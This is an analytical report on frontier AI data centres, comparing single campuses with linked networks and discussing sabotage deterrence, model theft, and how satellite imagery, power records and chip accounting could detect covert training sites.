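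| Size compared with Colossus 2 | About three times as large | Each less than a third as large |
| Construction workers | About 14,000 in one place | About 1,400 at each |
| Time with at least one site down, in 100 days | 2.4 hours | About 24 hours |
| Computing lost when one site fails | All of it | A tenth |

The worker figures scale up from Abilene's workforce in 2025. The failure figures assume that each site is down 0.1% of the time.

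Smaller sites usually get power sooner. Colossus 2 took about 14 months from land clearing to 490 MW of IT power, which is more than any of the ten sites would need. Nobody has built a 5 GW site, and the largest site Epoch AI expects in 2028 would need about 3 GW. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, says its 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW, but that figure describes the design, not a schedule.

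Splitting the project into ten 500 MW sites doesn't avoid the queue for grid connections, though. Epoch AI reports that US connection requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months. The ten sites save time only if each can use spare capacity nearby or generate its own power. A developer relying entirely on gas needs about the same total turbine capacity either way, but ten ordinary pipelines are easier to find than one that can supply 5 GW.

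Utilities also have reasons to prefer smaller customers. They pay for new lines and substations, and they worry that demand for AI will fall or that a young company will go bankrupt. If a 500 MW customer disappears, the utility has a reasonable chance of finding another. Epoch AI suggests that these worries are one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger companies to build their data centres.

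A very large customer can also destabilise the grid. Some US states use less than 10 GW in total, and demand from inference and experiments rises and falls much more than demand from training. Ten sites working on one run would still pause at the same moments to exchange updates, but each regional grid would handle swings from only 500 MW of equipment.

One campus needs fewer permits, but a single refusal can stop the whole project. A network needs approval from ten local authorities, though its owner can replace a site if one of them refuses. That flexibility matters more as opposition grows. Brookings reports that some US governors are turning to new taxes on data centres' energy use.

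Labour could favour either design. A single campus can move its electricians between buildings, but 14,000 workers would overwhelm most rural areas. Ten sites can draw on ten local labour markets, but some of those areas may lack the right skills or materials.

A network's reliability depends mostly on software. If a ten-site network keeps training on the other nine sites when one fails, it loses 0.1% of its computing, the same share as a single campus would. If the whole run stops whenever any site fails, it loses 1%. Saving progress, scheduling work and synchronizing the copies of the model are all harder across distant sites.

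A single campus also gives its owner more freedom to change training methods. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a method that needs heavy communication between all the chips may not work across a network. Recent trends favour networks, because developers now spend more computing on reinforcement learning rollouts, but a new discovery could reverse that trend. The loss would be limited, because each 500 MW site could still use the new method on its own 465,000 H100e. A 5 GW campus would also have slower connections between its buildings than inside them, as Meta's Prometheus does.

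A linked network has more room to grow than one large site. A 5 GW campus would need nearly all the power that one of the highest-capacity US power lines can carry, while the owner of a network can add another site elsewhere.

Epoch AI expects companies to link sites only as a last resort, because a single campus is simpler to run. It predicted single sites for projects of up to about a gigawatt, and networks for projects above 10 GW. Colossus 2 has already passed a gigawatt. For a 5 GW project today, two or three campuses of about 2 GW each look more practical than either design in the table. Developers are already building sites of about that size, and three sites are much easier to coordinate than ten.

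### Who can concentrate power and chips

A company has to find willing sellers of land, power and chips, and persuade regulators to approve the project. A government can order some of this. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) note that the government used the act over 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and that the original Manhattan Project relied on a similar authority.

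China's government can direct resources too, but it has far fewer chips. All the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need only around 3 GW. The Three Gorges Dam averages more than twice that even in its driest quarter. If the government were willing to take the power from other customers, it could put all of those chips beside that one dam. Spreading them across several sites would add engineering work without providing any more chips.

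### How large could a US national project become?

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that the US government could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 400 times as much computation as Grok 4's training used. They assumed that the government would take control of private AI computing and that spending would match the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, about $244 billion a year today.

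Two methods gave similar estimates of the available compute. Three years of spending at the level of the Apollo program would buy enough chips for 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. A projection of Nvidia's sales gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips in the United States, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

For power, Berg and Ho considered the hardest case, with every chip in one place. They estimated that the site would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. Their stated assumptions lead to roughly that figure:

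27 million H100e × 1.275 kW ≈ 34 GW

34 GW × 1.1 for cooling and losses ≈ 38 GW

38 GW × 0.4 for utilisation ≈ 15 GW

15 GW ÷ 2 for more efficient chips ≈ 7.5 GW

The third step is probably a mistake. Chips that do useful arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed still draw most of their maximum power, partly because moving data takes energy too. Without that step, the site would need about 19 GW. Abilene's ratio of computing to power gives 28 GW of facility power, though chips delivered in 2027 should be more efficient.

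The correction matters because Berg and Ho concluded that the government could power the whole project in one place. US developers planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired generation in 2027. Berg and Ho thought the government could concentrate that generation in one region, or expand an existing project, such as Abilene, with power taken from nearby plants. But 8.8 GW is less than half of 19 GW, so a project on this scale would need many sites or several more years.

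The government's money would also make less difference than it seemed to in 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment study described earlier, America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, 2.7 times the yearly budget in Berg and Ho's estimate. The government could instead contribute control over all the companies' chips at once.

Berg and Ho calculate that putting existing computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much, even with no new power. The five largest operating sites together have 4.9 million H100e, more than the hypothetical 5 GW campus would hold.

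Pooling existing sites would therefore serve a government in a hurry better than building one giant site. But the sites' current customers would lose their computing capacity, and New Carlisle uses different chips from the other four, which would make a shared pretraining run harder. The government would also have to finish the fibre links before all five sites could work on one pretraining run. Until then, it could use the largest site for pretraining and the others for rollouts and experiments.

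More computing power wouldn't speed up everything. Developers normally make trial runs before a large increase in scale, and Berg and Ho suggest that this may be partly why training GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A data centre that could decide which country leads in AI might become a military target. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang that this danger could prevent a race. Their argument goes roughly like this:

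1. A country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans in nearly every domain, could dominate all the others.
2. Its rivals would see this coming and would not wait for it to happen.
3. Data centres are expensive, exposed and slow to replace, so attacking them is easier than defending them.
4. Rivals could therefore disable a threatening project, starting with cyberattacks and covert sabotage and moving on to missiles if necessary.
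5. Since every country expects this, none makes an open bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. It calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

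Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the chance of each. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone developed superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the US would back down. The chance that all three steps hold is then about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show that a plausible argument can still be unlikely to hold at every step.

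Critics doubt that countries could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that neither side would know when to attack, so each would grow more paranoid about the other. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also criticises the lack of clear limits that countries could monitor.

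AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes. A country might attack because its rival had bought chips for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a real breakthrough because the rival had found a better algorithm and needed no new buildings. Both mistakes would be more likely if there were several laboratories with several sites each.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance is self-defence, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, with or without a doctrine. Even if so, this doesn't answer the objection that there are too many targets.

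*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* estimates how much an attack would delay each country in reaching superintelligence by projecting its computing capacity and removing a large part of it. In these projections, destroying 50–90% of existing computing had little effect because new chips soon replaced what was lost. Early attacks on chip factories caused much longer delays, but such attacks were less useful once the defender had installed most of the chips it needed.

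Even in the harshest scenario, in which the attacker kept destroying new data centres, an attack during the last year before superintelligence gained the attacker less than three years. Attacks on this scale would involve several dozen targets. After a single large strike on both data centres and factories, the defender could nearly cancel the effect by giving 90% of its surviving computing to its leading company.

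These estimates of the delays could be too low. The calculation assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned pace, although its author expects investors and insurers to avoid projects that might be bombed. To keep that pace, a government would have to be willing to pay instead.

### Does spreading out weaken the threat?

The number of sites matters most when an attacker wants to stop one particular training run. A country that wants to slow down all of a rival's AI has to hit dozens of sites, whether a single company uses one large site or a linked network.

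An attacker able to destroy three sites could destroy the 5 GW project's single campus, or at least stop it by hitting shared equipment such as substations. If the project were instead a network of ten sites, seven would survive, each with a complete copy of the model, and they could finish a 100-day run in about 143 days. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening AI sites for this reason. The UAE reached a similar conclusion after Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf.

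A single site is easier to defend, since one air defence system can cover all of it. A network also gives saboteurs a new target in the fibre cables between sites, and Delaney's list of possible attacks includes secretly hiring criminals to cut them. Two cuts in different parts of a ring could split the network. But repair crews can splice a cable far sooner than a developer can replace a destroyed data centre, and the separated sites could continue with rollouts in the meantime.

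Spreading out therefore weakens the threat of missiles much more than the threat of minor sabotage. This may not make the world safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A country that linked its sites and protected the cables well could push a frightened rival towards more violent options.

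Concentration is riskier for China than for the United States. China has fewer large AI sites, so an attacker would need to hit fewer targets, and its chip shortage would make losses harder to replace. Although a Chinese project beside one large dam would be easy to power, relying on it would be dangerous.

### Sites that a rival could destroy

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, published AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal that would deliberately make data centres vulnerable. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to slow down AI research and monitor each other's data centres. The project recommends the plan but puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

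The United States and China would keep building data centres during the slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, they could race to superintelligence with far more computing power than before. To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy the other's new sites. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes two ways to make this possible. One is to design the chips so that they stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The other is to build the sites within the rival's reach, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

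If the agreement broke down, China could seize the sites in Mongolia, though the Americans there would probably destroy their chips first. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing in Virginia, near Washington. The plan works best with a few large sites that the rival can reach quickly, so a widely spread network would undermine it.

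Tom Davidson challenges the plan in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. By the AI Futures Project's own estimates, ten times as much computing would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. Computing would grow a hundredfold by 2033, so self-improvement that would have taken a year could then take two weeks. The rival would have to detect the violation and destroy the sites within days, before the cheating country could finish the process or copy its model to a safe place.

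Davidson is most worried that the rival wouldn't act at all. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops the first attack, but here it could protect the violator, because a country that punished a violation would lose its own data centres in return.

Kokotajlo replies that the consequences should be severe, because nobody should destroy data centres over a tariff dispute. A country that expected to lose all its power would still act. But he accepts that a government might hesitate if it thought the rival's AI was probably safe, and that the rival could then go ahead. The threat would therefore be weakest when the danger was real but uncertain, which is probably the most likely case.

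The plan also needs countries that are willing to host the sites. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. He also says that making sites vulnerable doesn't necessarily make the situation stable. Kokotajlo says other countries could volunteer in return for money, part ownership or being able to see what happens inside. Such terms would give a host much more than the UAE has obtained so far.

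### Theft and eavesdropping

A linked network is harder to destroy than one large site, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the model from. With data parallelism, every site holds the whole model, so a thief who gets into any one of them can copy it. If, for illustration, each site independently had a 2% chance of a successful theft in a given year, ten sites would have an 18% chance of at least one. Ten sites also need more guards, technicians and contractors, any of whom could help a thief. Pipeline parallelism would reduce the risk, because no site would hold the whole model.

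The tightest security is hard to combine with linked training. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes data centres in AI 2040 where guards search people for USB drives and outside connections are so slow that sending out a model would take decades. Even if sending a trillion-parameter model took only ten years, at one byte per parameter, the connection would be limited to about 25 kilobits per second. Covenant-72B, a much smaller model, would need about 58 megabits per second to exchange updates every 500 steps, over 2,000 times as much.

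The developer could make an exception for links between its own secure sites. An intruder at one site might then be able to reach the others, so the least secure site would put all of them at risk.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that could resist attacks by well-equipped states. The sites would divide their systems into compartments and use devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND says developers can build such sites with existing technology. But they are designed for inference. When several sites share a pretraining run, each has to send data as well as receive it, so a developer couldn't block all outgoing traffic.

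A spy could also tap the cables, especially at junctions along hundreds of kilometres of unguarded route. The developer would presumably encrypt the traffic, and even a spy who broke the encryption would have to record about 260 exabytes (260 million terabytes) to collect every update from Epoch AI's 10 GW run. Reinforcement learning would be easier to exploit, because the training site sends out copies of the model and a spy would need to capture only one, which is about one terabyte for a trillion-parameter model.

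Guarding one site would not stop every security threat. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and a spy among a company's researchers may not need to enter a data centre. Fences and guards also can't stop compromised parts that arrive in legitimate deliveries. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with today's supply chains could bring in equipment containing hidden Chinese devices, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

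## Could a large training site be kept secret?

A country probably couldn't hide a training site as large as today's biggest ones. It might be able to hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, but there is little evidence, because nobody seems to have published a detection test against an operator who was trying to hide. Hiding the purpose of a visible site is much easier, since a satellite can photograph the cooling fans but not what the chips are doing.

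Concentrated power sources make little difference to whether a training site can be kept secret. The sites that need a giant power station are too big to hide, and enough power is available to smaller ones in many places.

### What a large site can't avoid producing

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. A site that draws 100 MW has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat, day and night. Denser chips can shrink the building, but they don't shrink the heat. Other traces come from building the site, powering it and keeping it running:

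| Trace | How outsiders can observe it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images show cleared land, foundations and roofs | An unfinished data centre can look like a warehouse |
| Cooling equipment | Detailed images show the type and number of units | Some designs have little equipment in view |
| Heat | Thermal cameras on satellites or drones | Other industries give off heat too |
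| Power supply | Images show substations, lines and turbines, and grid records show consumption | Utilities or governments control the records |
| Staff | Job advertisements, interviews, informants | Someone has to talk |
| Suppliers and money | Customs data, company accounts, financial intelligence | Many parts also have ordinary uses |

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to see that someone has cleared a field. Counting a data centre's cooling fans requires commercial images about 30 times sharper. These cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so an individual can afford to watch one site but not a whole country.

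A site keeps producing traces after it opens, because technicians and spare parts have to keep coming to deal with failures. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

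A site with 100,000 H100e would also cost about $3 billion at Epoch AI's prices, and that much money is hard to move without leaving records. *aml for ai as a verification mechanism*, an online proposal, suggests automatically combining such traces, including building permits, grid connection requests, job advertisements and water use.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI's researchers usually find data centres by reading company announcements, news reports, permits and social media, then looking for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to Amazon's in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and came across Amazon and Microsoft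 sites nearby.

Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and it covers 46% now. A small group without secret sources can evidently find a lot. But most of these sites aren't secret, and many have press releases and public permits. A covert site (one whose existence or purpose its operator hides from other states) would have neither, so we can't infer much from Epoch AI's success about how many covert sites it would find.

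Once the researchers have located a site, they estimate its IT power from its cooling equipment, as described earlier for Huawei's Horinger site. They use a statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by a factor for heat that doesn't come from the computing hardware.

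One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states how much water the towers can handle, which allows an independent check using standard industry conversions:

144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 cooling tons

48,160 × 4.396 kW ≈ 212 MW

The match is almost exact, but Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Elsewhere it compared the model's results with other references, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those. That range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Judging by product specifications, errors could reach a factor of two in either direction. The overall range given earlier, a factor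 of 1.4 in 80% of cases, seems the safest to use.

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

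These errors matter a lot for ranking companies but much less for finding a hidden site. Someone who estimates a suspicious building at 200 MW has found something important even if the true figure is 100 MW.

### What satellites showed at Ajman, Memphis and Rockdale

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what an experienced analyst could learn from images of two known sites.

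The first was Khazna's 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the UAE. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free image from the previous day showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the first phase to December 2026.

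An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing to suggest a data centre. The analyst knew what the site was because Khazna later identified it.

The second site was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. The analyst identified the main building, cooling towers, chillers, gas turbines and three substations. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 MW. Another looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's later statements. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200–500 MW for a site with an expected capacity of about 300 MW.

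The aerial photographs mentioned earlier also showed that xAI had broken its permits, because they showed 35 turbines and it had permission to install only 15. But a plane flew over the site specifically to take those photographs, and a government with a secret site wouldn't allow such a flight.

Both cases tested whether images can track a known site. Finding an unknown one is harder. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may not be feasible to find from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Substations don't always help, since those in China and the UAE are often indoors.

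Thermal images can show whether a site is running. The British company SatVu released one of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which uses about 700 MW, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, the image shows which cooling units, transformers and substations are active. It probably dates from 2023, because the satellite that took it failed that December. SatVu launched a replacement in March 2026.

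SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that it can often detect a data centre starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. It gives no error rates, and it sells the images. Rockdale was also an easy target because it is enormous and its location is well known.

Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometres, so covering all of China once would take about 600,000 images. Thermal images at this resolution are therefore much better for checking a suspicious site than for searching a country, unless other evidence narrows the area first.

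### Why detection gets difficult below about 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded in *How to Catch a GPU* that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them.

The reason is cooling. Large cooling towers and water-cooled chillers only make economic sense above 5–10 MW. A 10 MW AI site might occupy a building of just 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of big towers therefore stands out. Smaller sites look more ordinary:

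| Size | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The main test behind the threshold used an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. It found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total number of sites, so it's hard to judge how reliable the classifier is above 10 MW. If the sample had 30 sites above 10 MW, for example, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the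 real threshold could be anywhere in that range.

They don't report false alarms either, and these could decide whether the method works for a search. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million it examined. By one estimate, the whole world had only about 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023. This may explain why the Federation of American Scientists is so much less optimistic, since picking a data centre out of all the buildings in a country is harder than recognising one in a picture.

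Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 H100e figure rests on one analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

The threshold in H100e also depends on the chips. 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,000 H100e at Abilene's efficiency, but fewer than 5,000 at that of Huawei's Horinger site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that computing per watt has improved about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, the amount of computing that fits below 10 MW will double roughly every year and a half. A government would have to keep improving its detection to hold hidden computing to the same limit.

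Some important AI work needs far less than 10 MW. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study that found researchers had developed around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters that small. A secret training run at the frontier would leave far more evidence than secret research into better algorithms.

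### Electricity records

Data centres use a lot of power at a steady rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An unusually flat load in a utility's records could therefore point to a hidden site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments could obtain grid data by spying or measure the grid with their own devices. They could then estimate how much computing a site had done based on its total energy use.

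But several other kinds of business have flat loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated capacity of more than 10 GW, and smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. A utility would notice a 10 MW load, but couldn't tell from its size alone that it was an AI site. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the records, and on-site generation is becoming normal even for data centres that aren't secret.

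Power records are still useful alongside images, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. Suppose images would miss 30% of sites and power records would miss 50%. If those misses were independent, only 15% of sites would escape both methods. But a government hiding a site would try to defeat both, so the real figure would probably be higher.

### When the operator is trying to hide

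Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their work as under-investigated and very uncertain, so the range is closer to an informed judgement than a measurement.

A site with 100,000 H100e would be as large as the world's largest in September 2024, but about 7% of the size of Colossus 2 today. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 1 GW site, it could do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as Grok 4's training used. So a site that might escape detection could have trained a leading model in 2025, but it would now be much smaller than the largest sites.

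Hiding a training site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 GPUs would be harder for China than for the United States, because the site would need more electricity. It would need about 270 MW of facility power at the efficiency of China's Horinger site, compared with 105 MW at the efficiency of the US site in Abilene.

Teague and colleagues studied whether a site of 100,000 H100e could be hidden on the seabed. They found that thermal satellites probably couldn't detect it in most coastal waters once it was running, because it would warm the surface by less than the natural variation in temperature. But building it would require specialised shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which others can track, and ships would have to return repeatedly for repairs. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or ones disguised as ordinary industry, more likely.

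Intelligence agencies have ways to detect underground construction, but they can't always tell a data centre from another kind of tunnel or bunker. Instruments that pick up vibration or sound have to be near the site, so agencies can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

An operator also has to hide the site at every stage. A site that looks ordinary when finished may have been conspicuous during construction, and commercial imaging companies keep old images for years. Investigators who become suspicious in 2028 could check what the site looked like in 2026.

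A site the size of Colossus 2 looks almost impossible to hide. Clymer's smallest detectable sites stood out because of their cooling, and a site this large needs more than a hundred times as much. Iran's armed forces published the location of Stargate UAE before its owners did, although they had a reason to look because the project was famous.

### Does a large power station help?

A large dam or nuclear station nearby could help keep a training site secret in some ways. The station already has heavy transmission lines and substations, so the site might need little new equipment. Other heavy power users may be close by, as smelters often are, which makes another large load less surprising. A small diversion of power could also be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the station's output.

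The last point depends heavily on size. The table compares the facility power of a site at its peak with the average output of two stations described earlier:

| Site | Peak power | Share of Hanul's output | Share of Three Gorges' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e, Abilene's efficiency | 10 MW | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 H100e, Abilene's efficiency | 105 MW | 1.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 H100e, Horinger's efficiency | 270 MW | 4% | 2.5% |
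| Colossus 2 | 1.7 GW | 24% | 16% |

Both stations' output already varies by far more than 105 MW, so nobody looking at published figures would notice that much missing. Diverting 1.7 GW would be like permanently losing more than one of Hanul's reactors. Other customers would have to get that power elsewhere, and grid engineers would know.

Outsiders might also notice electricity missing from a known power station, depending on who shares the grid. At Itaipu, Brazil would immediately notice if it lost a gigawatt that it normally buys from Paraguay. China's government controls both Three Gorges and the grid around it, so it could move power between customers and publish whatever figures it liked. These are inferences from the stations' output, and no published study seems to have tested whether outsiders would notice.

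Investigators can also focus their search on the areas around large power stations, because a gigawatt is available in only a limited number of places. A few hundred thermal images could cover the surroundings of a few hundred large stations, compared with the 600,000 needed for all of China. Nuclear stations get particular attention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has its own team of satellite image analysts. A data centre further from the station needs a power line, and images can show a new line and where it ends.

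Military reactors might avoid some of these problems because they don't have to supply a public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the US has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which one large naval reactor might supply. They consider it feasible, though not trivial, for a state to arrange hundreds of megawatts in secret. But a site as large as Colossus 2 would need about 13 reactors of 130 MW each, and rival militaries already watch nuclear-powered ships and the yards that build them.

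A concentrated power source could therefore help a state somewhat in hiding a site of around 100 MW. But a state could also get 100 MW from ordinary grids, industrial areas or gas turbines in many countries, which would give investigators far more places to search. If secrecy were the main goal, an unremarkable location would probably be better than the area around a famous dam.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. If low-communication training lets several such clusters work together, a secret programme could avoid large power sources.

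### Hiding the purpose of a visible site

Outsiders may not know what a data centre does even when its location is public. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the Nebraska site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e, but lists its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". If researchers can't be sure who is using an openly operated site, they would struggle to prove that a site in a closed country was training a particular model.

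A site's appearance reveals little about what its computers are used for. Rockdale's chillers and substations would look much the same if the machines inside were training AI instead of mining Bitcoin. Data centres for AI and other work can look alike too, though AI sites tend to have more cooling for their size. Training and inference can use the same chips in the same building. The heavy traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, so someone monitoring its outside connections might see only occasional data transfers.

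Detailed measurements of a site's power use might help distinguish training from inference. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider such measurements useful but too coarse to show whether a particular training run breaks the rules. Taking them would also normally require equipment at the site, and so the owner's permission.

A government could hide a training run in an existing commercial data centre. Satellite images would show no new construction, cooling equipment or power line. Although the largest sites are the hardest to hide, they may be the easiest to misuse in this way, because everyone already expects them to use a lot of power and employ a lot of people.

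People are the main weakness of any attempt to keep a large training site secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for the first Gemini models, and these lists probably left out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 1,000 insiders independently had a 0.1% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so that year would be 63%. The real chance depends on how loyal or frightened the insiders are. A project could also involve fewer people if AI does more of the research.

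Governments could encourage insiders to come forward. Scher suggests rewards, anonymous channels and asylum for informants and their families. A US programme for reporting financial crime offers informants 10–30% of the resulting fines and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But US courts can protect informants, and someone inside a secret military project would face much greater danger.

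Inspectors could settle many of the remaining doubts by entering the site, if an agreement gave them the right. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any facility in another member country at short notice, and the host can't refuse. No country has ever used that right, as Scher notes, so even a strong right to inspect may not help if governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

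Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements to other methods, because a determined state could evade both. They still consider them useful, since a state hiding a site has to spend more and involve more people who could reveal it. Scher and Thiergart recommend watching data centre construction but relying mainly on chip records, because the chips come from far fewer factories than there are buildings to search.

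## How large could a secret programme be?

A state could probably hide a few hundred thousand H100e, and perhaps as many as a million. It would run short of chips long before it ran short of electricity. A secret programme with 500,000 H100e would need about 0.1% of the electricity China generates, but more than half of the AI computing capacity that Huawei will make in 2026.

### Following chips from the factory

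Chip accounting means tracing AI chips from the factory to their owners and working out how many are unaccounted for. It is possible because few companies make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

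Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could follow every new chip through production, testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and stop production at any factory whose chips they couldn't follow. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. If governments controlled all new chips, they would only have to search for those that existed before the controls began.

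This works better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's. Chinese factories make Huawei's processors and some of the memory, so foreign investigators would have to estimate their output unless China let inspectors in.

### How many chips are missing?

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's ownership data, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million H100e and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

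The last step is a judgement. If further work traced only half of the remainder, more than 2 million H100e would still be untraced.

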